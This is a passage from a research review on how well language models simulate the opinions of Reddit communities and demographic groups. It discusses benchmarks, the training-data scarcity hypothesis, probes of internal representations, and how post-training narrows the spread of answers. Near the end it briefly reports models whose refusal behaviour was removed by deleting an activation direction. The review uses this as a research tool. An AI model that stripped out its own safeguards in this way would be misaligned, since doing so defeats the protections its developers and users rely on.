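A similar tension appears when models write freely, since text that is easy to trace to a community may not resemble what its members write. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a small model on comments from 112 subreddits about urban life, grouping the users differently for each version. When they grouped users by subreddit, a classifier could identify the community behind the model's text most easily, with a score of 0.26 where chance would give about 0.10. But this version's text was also the least like real comments. It scored 0.08 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text that approaches 1 when they match, while a version that grouped users by what they wrote about scored 0.21. Five versions of one model are not much evidence, and these measures reflect wording more than opinion.

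### Predicting what a community votes for

Questions written by GPT-4o differ from real discussion. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 real comments from 15 subreddits devoted to games, science, questions and answers, advice or politics. In each community, half of the comments came from the top 5 percent by votes and half from the bottom 70 percent. The models had to identify the comments that the community had valued highly.

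The researchers scored the results with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a model that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of its accuracy on valued comments and its accuracy on ordinary ones.

| Model | Comment only | With the community's name and description | With the comment it replied to as well |
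|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Naming and describing the community added 0.01 to 0.03. With plain prompts, the models missed over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued. A model that recognises 20 percent of valued comments and rejects 95 percent of the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.58.

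Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often mistook short, funny or sweary comments for low effort, and it dismissed gaming communities' in-jokes as irrelevant. On r/AskHistorians it made the opposite mistake, approving comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Prompts that made the models reason or consider a community's values cut the share of missed comments by nearly 30 percentage points, but they barely improved AUROC because the models also approved more of the ordinary comments.

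The comments contain more information than the prompted models used. ModernBERT, a much smaller text classifier, reached an average of 0.74 after training on each community separately, and 0.73 after training on all 15 together. Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on the particular community, but the similar scores make this less certain, since most of what the classifier learned may have been what Reddit users in general vote for. However, each separate classifier had far less training data, which could hide the benefit of learning local norms. Some norms do differ between communities, as supportive language was associated with approval in the advice communities and with disapproval in the gaming ones.

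Political communities were the easiest to predict for nearly every model. GPT-4o scored 0.62 on them and 0.55 on science, so a contentious subject did not make this task harder. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. Votes also depend on when a comment appears and how many people see it, so even a perfect judge of the text would make mistakes.

### Reactions to the news

A community's reputation may help a model even less in predicting the community's reaction to a particular event. In *HANDLE WITH CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) built the CARE benchmark from 9,947 of the most upvoted replies to 2,166 news articles about Covid from 2020, in 207 subreddits. Two versions of Google's Gemini wrote one comment for each post, given the article alone, the article and the subreddit's name, or both plus the subreddit's description of itself and an instruction to reason about the community's values. GPT-5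 then labelled the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments.

Naming the community made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at capturing which communities were more positive overall and which had more varied reactions. Its comments on individual articles improved less, matching the community's attitude 63 percent of the time, up from 59, and one of the tones in the real replies 42 percent of the time, up from 36. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on both measures when given the name.

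Wen and colleagues call this a collapse, which is too strong for the attitudes. The community's own most upvoted comment matched the overall attitude only 68 percent of the time, and a comment with a random tone would match it 40 percent of the time, so 63 percent is close to the practical limit. Tone had more room for improvement. With only the article, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote sarcastic comments 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the real ones. After reasoning about the community, it used sarcasm exactly as often as people did, but not on the same stories, and its tones matched the real replies less often than when it was given only the community's name.

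The simulated comments were also too negative about news that the community had taken calmly or welcomed, and they used fewer tones. When given the subreddit's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 68 groups of related tones, while the most upvoted real replies, one per post, used 106. The full set of real replies used 136 groups, but it was over four times as large as the simulated set.

Adding the community's name improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's match on tone in 95 communities and worsened it in 75. This could mean the model represents some communities accurately and stereotypes others. The split could also be partly luck, since each community contributed only about ten posts. Wen and colleagues did not investigate in which kinds of community the match worsened.

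The name helped more in STEER-BENCH, where it added about 6 to 8 points for the strongest models, probably because GPT-4o had looked for questions that separate the two communities. Ordinary comments and news stories aren't selected that way, and much of what people say about them would fit in many subreddits.

### Who is missing from the forums

The correct answers in STEER-BENCH came from GPT-4o, so the test may favour similar models. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had the top score in seven of the 19 domains and came close to the much larger Llama overall, which could reflect such a bias. Any bias was probably modest, though, because Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from another developer, scored less than two points below GPT-4o-mini when both were given examples and the subreddit's name. Having members of each subreddit mark the answers would show whether the test is biased.

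The paired design also leaves out everyone who falls between the two communities. Someone who wants children but has none belongs in neither r/Parenting nor r/childfree, and a parent who regrets having children might agree with both. A believer who accepts same-sex marriage may be an active member of r/Christianity, but an item with one correct answer can't represent that view if most members disagree.

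A language model that imitated r/Christianity perfectly would still not represent Christians, most of whom never post there. Reddit's users are disproportionately English-speaking and comfortable with technology, and frequent posters write most of the text. For *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), Borenstein, Arora and colleagues trained classifiers to detect ten basic values, such as tradition and security, in posts from 11,616 subreddits. They found that r/religion and r/atheism both discuss tradition often and are both negative about it. Earlier surveys in 15 countries had found that religious people tend to favour tradition.

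Forums seem to resemble the public in some comparisons but not others. Within the United States, people wrote more about tradition in the subreddits of more conservative states, and how much they wrote about it had a correlation of 0.63 with survey measures of each state's religiosity. Across 32 countries, however, the values expressed in national subreddits were almost unrelated to those people reported in surveys, with an average correlation of −0.03. Some of this mismatch may come from the classifiers, which often disagreed with human readers, or from machine translation into English. But a model that learned about a country mainly from its subreddit could easily get that country's values wrong.

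## Whether scarce training data explains the gaps

Forums leave many people out, and the rest of the training data may too. The scarcity hypothesis is that a model represents a group or topic badly because its training data contains little text by or about it. If that is right, adding more such text and changing nothing else would bring the model's answers for a group closer to those its members actually give. Training a large model twice to check this is expensive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

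### By members, about them, or against a rival

"Prevalence" can mean how much a group's members write, how much other people write about them, or how much text contrasts their view with a rival group's. These amounts can differ widely. Few Amish people post online, but outsiders have written a great deal about them. People over 65 write a lot, but they seldom mention their age when they write about everyday subjects such as bus service.

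| Kind of text | Invented example | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a member | "They've cut the number 12 bus again." | A real opinion, but not that the writer is over 65 |
| Written by an outsider | "Pensioners never forgive a government that touches the buses." | The group's reputation, which may be wrong |
| Contrasting two groups | "Pensioners want more buses, but students want cheaper rent." | How the groups differ, but not how many members disagree |

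A model that learned about a group mostly from outsiders would tend to repeat stereotypes, and one that learned mostly from contrasts between groups would tend to exaggerate their differences. More text of either kind might not improve fidelity at all. The most useful text would explicitly link members' own opinions to their group, but Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that such links are rare in pretraining data.

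A group's share of the training data also has different effects from the absolute amount. Suppose a group's members wrote 2 percent of a trillion words. Their views will have little influence on the answer to a prompt that doesn't mention the group. If the prompt names the group, the other 98 percent matters much less, and 20 billion words may be plenty if enough of them identify the writer as a member. An unbalanced corpus can therefore explain a model's own opinions more easily than its errors when it answers as a member of a group.

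### Counts of names and facts

The clearest link between word counts and a model's internal representations comes from research on facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as which instrument a musician plays, in three models with public training data. For each relation, they looked for a single linear formula that turns the model's representation of a subject ("Miles Davis") into its representation of the matching object ("trumpet"). To test each formula, they used it to edit the representation of the subject and checked whether the model then named a different subject's object, such as another musician's instrument.

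The formulas worked better for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 when counting only the subjects and 0.59 when counting only the objects. A formula was almost certain to work well once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average, depending on the model, regardless of when in training this happened.

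If models learn opinions the way they learn facts, how often a group's name appears is a poor guide to what a model has learned about the group, and how often the name appears near a particular view is a better one. But unlike facts, opinions vary within a group. "Catholic" and "contraception" often appear together because of the Church's teaching, but counting how often they do can't show what share of Catholics follow it. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work.

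Models can do worse on names that are mentioned more often. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out the name of a place, person, food or drink from a passage, using names associated with Arab and Western culture. They estimated how common each name is from a large public collection of web text. The models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 mentions. In Arabic, the models often did badly on names with fewer than ten mentions, as expected if scarce data were the cause, but also on names with more than a million.

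Many of those very common names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for instance, also means "flipped". In Arabic passages, Llama 3.3 picked out 81 percent of Arab place names and 96 percent of Western ones, but in English translations of the same passages it found nearly all of both. Identifying names is a very different task from representing opinions, but group labels can be ambiguous too. "Orthodox" may refer to Christians or Jews, and "liberal" means different things in American and European politics, so a high count for either word could combine mentions of several groups.

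### Counts of political text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the public training data of three model families. They had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, for pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% |
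| RefinedWeb, for pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% |
| The Pile, for pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% |
| Olmo 3's example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% |
| Olmo 3's preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones throughout the training data, most of all in post-training. Right-leaning text is a small share of the Dolma 3 corpus, but it is not scarce. The corpus takes up about four terabytes, and if its right-leaning documents are of typical length, they amount to tens of gigabytes, or as much text as tens of thousands of books.

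Ceron and colleagues then compared the balance of opinion in the documents with the models' answers to 239 policy statements, grouped into eight issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. But each correlation is calculated from only eight issues, and the pretraining collections are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it never saw nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also caution that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

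These results concern the models' own stances, not how well the models represent a group's stances. No published study seems to compare the amount of political text in training data with how faithfully models represent particular groups. The documents' topics don't show whether scarce data explains the gaps either. Christianity was a common subject of the right-leaning documents, but a document about Christianity may come from a believer, a critic or a reporter.

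A study of this kind would also need a measure of fidelity that a model can't do well on by luck. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked the assistant version of Olmo 3.1, without naming a country, to state what percentage of people would choose each answer to questions from the World Values Survey. They then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's real answers matched the model's. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no text in Mongolian. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's, as one would expect even if it had learned nothing about Mongolians. When Liu and colleagues mixed in the model's token probabilities, which favour one or two answers much more strongly, Mongolia fell to tenth.

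### Whether polarised subjects are easier to learn

How people write about a subject may matter as much as how often they write about it. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Debate.org, a website where people took sides on propositions about subjects ranging from God to chess. Nine small open models predicted whether a user would agree with a proposition, given either no information about the user, personal traits such as age and education, the user's earlier stances, or both traits and stances. The table gives the models' average macro F1 score, which weights performance on "agree" and "disagree" equally and is about 50 for random guessing.

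| Subject | No information | Traits | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Music | 50.4 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Malone and colleagues suggest that people on opposite sides of a polarised subject write in more distinct ways, which makes the sides easier for a model to learn. They also suggest that religious and political beliefs are more closely connected to one another than tastes are, but they tested neither idea.

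The choice of traits offers a simpler explanation. The traits included each user's religion and political ideology. One prompt described a user as agnostic and asked whether that person thinks the creation of the universe requires a God, a question that takes little knowledge of agnostics to answer. No listed trait indicates a person's taste in music so directly. If sharp contrasts in text do help, they would mainly help with each side's typical view, which STEER-BENCH rewards, and not with the spread of views among believers.

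### Opinions inside the model

Probes offer a more direct test of scarcity. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, $x$. A linear probe turns this list into predicted shares for the answers to a survey question:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{w_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot x}} ,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights for answer $k$. Researchers leave the model as it is and adjust only the weights, until the predicted shares match real survey results as closely as possible. They then test the probe on data they left out of the fitting.

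The model calculates its own answer probabilities in the same way, from the numbers in its last layer and a fixed list of weights for each token, called the token's unembedding. But the model uses the same weights for the token "A" whether the letter is a survey answer, a school grade or a vitamin, so there is little reason to expect them to produce accurate survey percentages.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), compared probes with the models' own answers for 22 demographic groups on a wide range of topics. The probes matched people's answers 52 to 66 percent better than the models' own answers did, and performed about as well as further training of the model with nearly 300 times less computation. The researchers found that information about opinions built up quickly in the middle layers, and they traced its loss to the unembeddings.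 They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers closer to the group's real answers or further away.

These results count against simple scarcity, since a probe should recover little about a group's opinions from a model that never learned them. Scarcity could still explain the gaps in a narrower way, if the training data contains plenty about what groups think but very few examples of people with a stated identity answering multiple-choice questions. A model trained on that data would lack practice with the format, and more text about the group would not help much.

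However, a probe also learns from survey answers, so some of the knowledge it shows may come from the survey rather than the model. Suppose 60 percent of Americans support a policy and a model's own answer is 95 percent. A probe that predicts 60 percent might have read that figure from the model's internal numbers. Or those numbers might only identify the question, and the probe might have learned the figure from other groups' answers to it. Either way, the probe would be 35 points more accurate than the model's answer. Testing on new questions rules out this kind of copying, but a probe could still learn general habits of respondents, such as avoiding extreme answers.

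*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examines 169 groups defined by pairs of traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, mostly in a small base model, Mistral-7B. For groups defined by age and party, the distance from the real answers was 0.300 for the model's own answers and 0.211 for a probe. Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question reduced the distance to 0.133. The probe did worse than this average even though Robbani fitted it on every group except the one being tested, so it could draw on the same answers.

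The probes also failed to identify which groups were more in favour on a given question. The correlation between their ranking of the groups and the real one was at most 0.07, while the model's own answers reached 0.11 and the survey data would have allowed more than 0.8. The probes improved the prediction for each question but added almost nothing about the differences between groups. Jahanparast and colleagues' figure of 52 to 66 percent is likewise an overall improvement, so it doesn't measure how much the probes captured about particular groups. Their experiments with group features are better evidence on that point because the model itself produced the answers.

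Robbani distinguishes three properties that "knowledge" can refer to. Information about a group is readable if a probe can extract it, faithful if groups that differ in surveys are also far apart inside the model, and used if it affects the model's answers. Robbani found that, over hundreds of questions, the distances between groups at the best points in the model had a correlation of up to 0.63 with the distances in surveys. The model had apparently learned roughly how opinions differ among American groups, but not precisely enough to help with a single question.

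Yet the model barely used this map. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt, such as an old Republican with a young Democrat, moved the predictions by less than 2 percent of their total error. When Robbani copied internal activity from one group's prompt into another's, the effect on the answers was clearest for groups defined by race and ideology, where the map was among the least faithful. These experiments cover a single small model, and Bang and colleagues' results for the weekly American poll showed that the strongest current assistants respond to group descriptions far better. Still, the experiments show that a model can arrange groups fairly well internally and give nearly the same answer for all of them.

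### What extra training supplies

If scarce data explains the gaps, adding data should also help, and it does. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, which contains 3,362 survey questions and the answers of 22 American groups. They trained four models to match the percentage of each group that chose each answer, then tested them on Pew questions about new topics and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 32 to 46 percent smaller than with the best alternative method.

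Suh and colleagues used base models, so training on survey data can't simply have reversed a narrowing of answers caused by post-training. But a model trained on survey data can learn what groups think, how widely answers usually spread, and how to respond to a lettered question. Before this training, the distance between Llama 2 7B's answers and people's answers to the Pew questions was 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from giving every option an equal share. The model may have scored so poorly because it couldn't interpret the prompt.

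The training closed between 38 and 54 percent of the possible gap for each of the 22 groups. The average improvement for age groups was 45 percent, even though the new data contained no results by age. If the training had mainly filled gaps in knowledge, it should have helped most with the groups the model knew least about, and little with groups missing from the new data.

| Group | Distance before | Distance after |
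|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| People over 65 | 0.195 | 0.115 |
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| High school graduates | 0.144 | 0.092 |

Training on a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement. Early gains are common in any further training, so this is weak evidence by itself. Together with the similar gains across groups, however, it suggests that much of what the models learned was general.

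Some of it did concern groups. Before the training, naming an education level in the prompt did not bring Llama 2's answers closer to those of people with that education. Afterwards it did, and the errors grew with the distance between the level in the prompt and the real respondents' level, as they should. The training data had covered only two of the six education levels. Either the model already had information about the other four and learned to use it, or it placed them between the two it had seen. This improvement may not carry over to other countries, since the models da Silva and colleagues trained on Mexican answers got no better at telling Mexicans apart.

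Training on one subject also improves answers on others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small assistant, Llama 3.2 1B, on survey questions about one of eight subjects at a time and tested it on the other seven. Answers improved for all but one pairing of training and test subjects. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions, after training on Covid or politics.

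Jo's explanation is that the subjects are related, which is plausible for those pairs. *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs* also suggests that models have learned from their training data how opinions on different topics go together. But a model can't learn much about Americans' religious beliefs from Covid questions, so gains in nearly every combination suggest a more general cause.

One possible explanation for the gaps is the spread of the answers. Jo also tried changing only the sampling temperature, which alters the spread but adds no information about anyone's opinions. This reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while training on a mixture of subjects reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. Changing the temperature therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that training did. The same adjustment barely changed the distance for Robbani's base model, from 0.300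 to 0.298, so overly narrow answers were probably a problem with Jo's assistant and not with language models in general.

### Gaps that look like missing knowledge

Missing knowledge is most plausible as an explanation for countries with little presence on the English-language internet. Even the strongest models in Bang and colleagues' study did worse on surveys of Africa and Latin America. Liu and colleagues tested six models on 11 countries and regions, comparing how closely each model's answers matched local opinion with how accurately it answered questions about everyday culture there. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.86, so the models usually matched opinion more closely in places where they answered the culture questions more accurately. However, 11 places is a small sample, and the models were giving their own answers instead of answering on behalf of a country. A model that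 defaulted to Western answers on both culture and opinion would produce the same correlation.

Scarce training data is also a likely explanation for the gaps in how models represent narrow combinations of traits. For groups defined by both race and religion, Robbani found that the model's internal arrangement matched the survey only weakly, with a correlation between 0.21 and 0.32, and changed with the wording of the prompt. The match was also weak in a second model family. The survey data was reliable enough to allow a much higher correlation, so the model did represent these groups poorly. Text that connects, say, Asian Hindus with their views on taxation is presumably rare, although Robbani did not count it.

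Scarce training data is a much weaker explanation for large American groups. Dolma 3 alone contains an enormous amount of right-leaning text, and in Suh and colleagues' tests, training on survey data reduced the error for Republicans by nearly half and helped everyone else about as much. A shortage of text about Republicans is therefore probably not the main reason models misrepresent them, though it could account for part of the error. After the training, the models' distance from the survey results on the Pew questions was about 0.1, compared with an expected 0.03 for a fresh sample of real respondents. Suh and colleagues estimate that even 25 times as much survey data would reduce the distance for one of their models only to 0.07.

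## Comparing models before and after post-training

The training data contains plenty of text about large American groups, so the errors in how models represent them may come from what developers do after pretraining. Researchers test this by giving the same questions to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. The two share an architecture and pretraining text, so any difference in their answers must come from the later training or from how the researchers asked.

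### Answer format and bundled training

Base models and assistants rarely get the same prompt, which is a serious problem for comparing them. Researchers usually give the base model an interview or questionnaire to continue and the assistant an instruction. A base model that misreads the list of options may pick letters almost at random, so its answers look varied for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions.

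*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shows how much the format can matter. The researchers gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a large demographic survey, and measured the probability each model gave to each answer. After they adjusted for the strong effects of the options' order and labels, the models' answers were on average no closer to Americans' answers than a uniform distribution over the options. Even the instruction-tuned models' answers had higher entropy than those of any human population in the comparison. These models are old, but this method would suggest that assistants' answers are too varied, while most later studies find them too narrow.

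Post-training also has several stages, and comparing an assistant with its base model measures only their total effect. A few developers release the intermediate versions. The most useful are the Tulu and Olmo series from the Allen Institute for AI, which researchers can test after each stage.

### Less spread at the same accuracy

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models using 10,000 real answers from the World Values Survey. For each answer, a model received a description of the respondent of about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and had to predict the person's answer. The six test questions ranged from the importance of family to whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the respondents came from 12 countries.

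Ziaei measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, for each question in each country, and averaging the ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's. The distance in the table is the earth mover's distance, in steps on the answer scale. All five models start from the base model Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Answers predicted exactly | Spread relative to people | Distance from people |
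|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Meta's assistant version | 50.7% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The base model's answers varied too much and the assistants' varied too little, although each model correctly predicted about half of people's answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody would be right 52.6 percent of the time, more often than any of these models.

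The base model's extra variety was partly noise. Its predictions missed individual respondents' answers by 1.12 steps on average, compared with 0.92 for Meta's assistant, so it predicted many of its unusual answers for the wrong people. It came closest to the overall distribution of people's answers, but with only six questions, the margins of error for the base model and Meta's assistant overlap heavily.

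Ziaei took each model's single most likely answer for each persona, which by itself reduces the spread of answers. Ziaei estimates that a model that always gave the average answer of people with each profile would have a ratio of only about 0.31. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to represent how much people vary. The change between versions is better evidence, but the largest change, between the base model and the first Tulu version, coincides with a switch from a text-completion prompt to a chat prompt.

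The results by country are harder to attribute to the prompt. For the base model, the ratio was 1.21 in five Western countries and 1.22 in the other seven. After training on example answers, it was 0.81 in the Western countries and 0.43 in the others. A new prompt format might narrow answers everywhere, but there is no obvious reason for it to narrow Nigerians' answers more than Australians'. Scarce data could contribute, since a model trained on little text about how Nigerians differ may produce the same answer for all of them. Ziaei finds this plausible but did not measure how much text about each country was in the models' training data.

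### Playing respondents and estimating percentages

Post-training can make a model better at estimating what percentage of a group gives each answer, but worse at simulating respondents one at a time. Grief-Albert and colleagues call these tasks estimation and emulation. The improvement in estimation suggests that post-training doesn't destroy the model's knowledge of public opinion.

They compared three base models with their assistant versions on Pew's economic questions, for the American public and for Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, high-income people, and Protestants. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the real ones. Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.271.

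| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The losses in emulation are much larger than the gains in estimation. The assistants' interviews were also much more repetitive than the base models', sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences. Because the interviews offered no lettered options, a preference for certain letters or positions can't explain the result. A version of the test based on token probabilities also gave a result in the same direction.

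The base models' advantage could still come largely from spreading answers widely, since their emulation was hardly closer to people than an equal split across the answers would be. But they also captured some real structure, and did better than the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons on earth mover's distance, which accounts for the order of the answers. Groups that were far apart in the survey also tended to be far apart in the base models' interviews, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistants.

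The size of the differences between groups changed even more. Differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the assistants. In all three pairs of models, post-training turned understated differences between groups into exaggerated ones and made the answers within each group more alike. The evidence on structure is weaker, because there were only six groups and the two versions of Olmo 3 32B had almost the same correlation.

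Good estimation may require a fairly large model. Neither version of Olmo 3 7B did better than equal shares, and the three smallest open models in Bang and colleagues' study also struggled to state realistic percentages. Before the researchers corrected them, predictions based on those models' token probabilities were worth between 1.3 and 3.9 respondents, less than the 4.4 for equal shares. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best estimates in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, at 0.142, but Anthropic has not released its base model. Nobody outside the leading companies can therefore check whether their strongest models lose as much in emulation.

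### Which stage narrows the answers

In Ziaei's results for Tulu 3, training on example answers removed about half of the spread, and preference training then restored a little. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examines the answers of 105 models to prompts such as "Pick a word" and follows a few of the models through training. In the Olmo series, training on example answers also reduced the spread. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the entropy of the answers fell from 5.88 to 2.44 bits, which is like going from 59 equally common answers to about five.

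Part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer questions, since the base model often continued the text instead. The share of replies that matched the most common answer among all the models rose from 23 percent before post-training to 54 percent after. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of plausible answers, the rise was smaller, from 44 to 58 percent.

These results don't fit the idea that mode seeking in preference training causes most of the narrowing. Training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, and that loss penalises a model for leaving answers out, so the examples are a more likely cause than the loss. As Dierking and colleagues note, if each prompt comes with one correct answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with certainty. A model that sees millions of such examples may learn to give only one answer to any question.

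*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares models trained on different sets of examples. Olmo 3 7B comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both went through the same three kinds of training, but with different data. Another set of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each model 15 tasks, had it answer every prompt 16 times, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much variety remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

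| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | 93% |

The Think version learned from example answers written by just two other models, and it lost most of its variety in the process. The Instruct version started from the Think version after that stage and regained some variety by learning from a broader collection of examples, so example answers can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. Preference training reduced variety more in the Instruct version, which had more left to lose. Which stage removes the most variety therefore depends on the data, and results from one series of models can't show which training method is responsible in general.

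Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems, and losing those doesn't reduce fidelity. But the Think version also lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, where there is no single correct answer.

Other models lose variety in preference training too. *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, NAACL 2025) compared populations simulated by language models with people on tasks such as associating words with colours. Models with preference training generally showed less conceptual diversity than versions trained only to follow instructions, and no model was as diverse as people.

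### Lost steerability and a neutral voice

A narrow default would matter less if a model could still answer from another point of view on request. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, this ability declined too. It did so under all three methods they tried: training on example answers, preference training with a separate reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a reward model. It declined further when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

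The damage appeared earlier in multiple-choice answers than in free text. Some versions always chose the favoured side's option, whichever side the researchers asked for, but could still argue for the other side in their own words. With more training, their free-text answers deteriorated too. A multiple-choice test may therefore exaggerate the loss for a user who wants a written description, at least at first.

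Post-training can also make a model sound neutral without removing what it has learned about politics. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often wrote as a partisan, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant described the health policy neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

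Tam also scored the sentences along a partisan direction in the model's internal activity. The direction came from earlier research, in which a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress separated Republicans from Democrats very well (AUROC 0.935). The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the assistant's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model's highest score came from a single sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 in the base model to 0.070 in the assistant.

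Tam concludes that partisan information remains in the assistant but no longer determines what it writes. The probe's success is evidence that the information remains, as is the earlier finding that pushing the assistant's activity along the partisan direction could reverse its stance. As evidence that the information no longer determines the text, Tam reports that pushing both versions along directions linked to particular kinds of political rhetoric made the base model's text more partisan, while the assistant's stayed balanced.

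The narrower range of scores is weaker evidence. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because the probe came from the assistant. One model and one probe can show that a neutral voice and partisan knowledge can coexist, but not how often they do. Tam also never asked either version to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, so the study doesn't measure fidelity for those groups.

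### How much refusal training contributes

There is good evidence that post-training generally narrows the range of answers a model gives, but how much of this is due to refusal training is unknown. No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without refusal examples and then compared both versions' answers with those of real groups.

In the closest experiment, from *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, which models accept in one version and reject in the other. They measured how much less often a model faithfully summarised the version with the rejected claim. They then ran the Tulu 3 training twice on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, once with all the data and once without the safety examples.

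Removing the safety examples made summaries on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, more faithful by 2.2 points after training on example answers and by 7.5 points after preference training. On political, moral and historical controversies, the model summarized the two versions of a document almost equally well whether or not it had seen safety examples. Across all topics, the gap between welcome and unwelcome claims after preference training fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

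If opinions work in the same way, refusal training would distort how models represent them on a few topics that developers treat as dangerous and have little effect on ordinary political disagreement. But a model summarising a document can read the claim there, whereas a model answering for conservative Muslims or gun owners has to infer their views, and caution could affect that inference differently.

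Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used finished models from which others had removed refusal behaviour by deleting the direction in internal activity associated with refusing. The models predicted how roughly 600 people in Taiwan answered each of 14 political questions, given those people's answers to 28 other questions and the overall results.

| Model | Exact answers, original | Refusal removed | Spread relative to people, original | Refusal removed |
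|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

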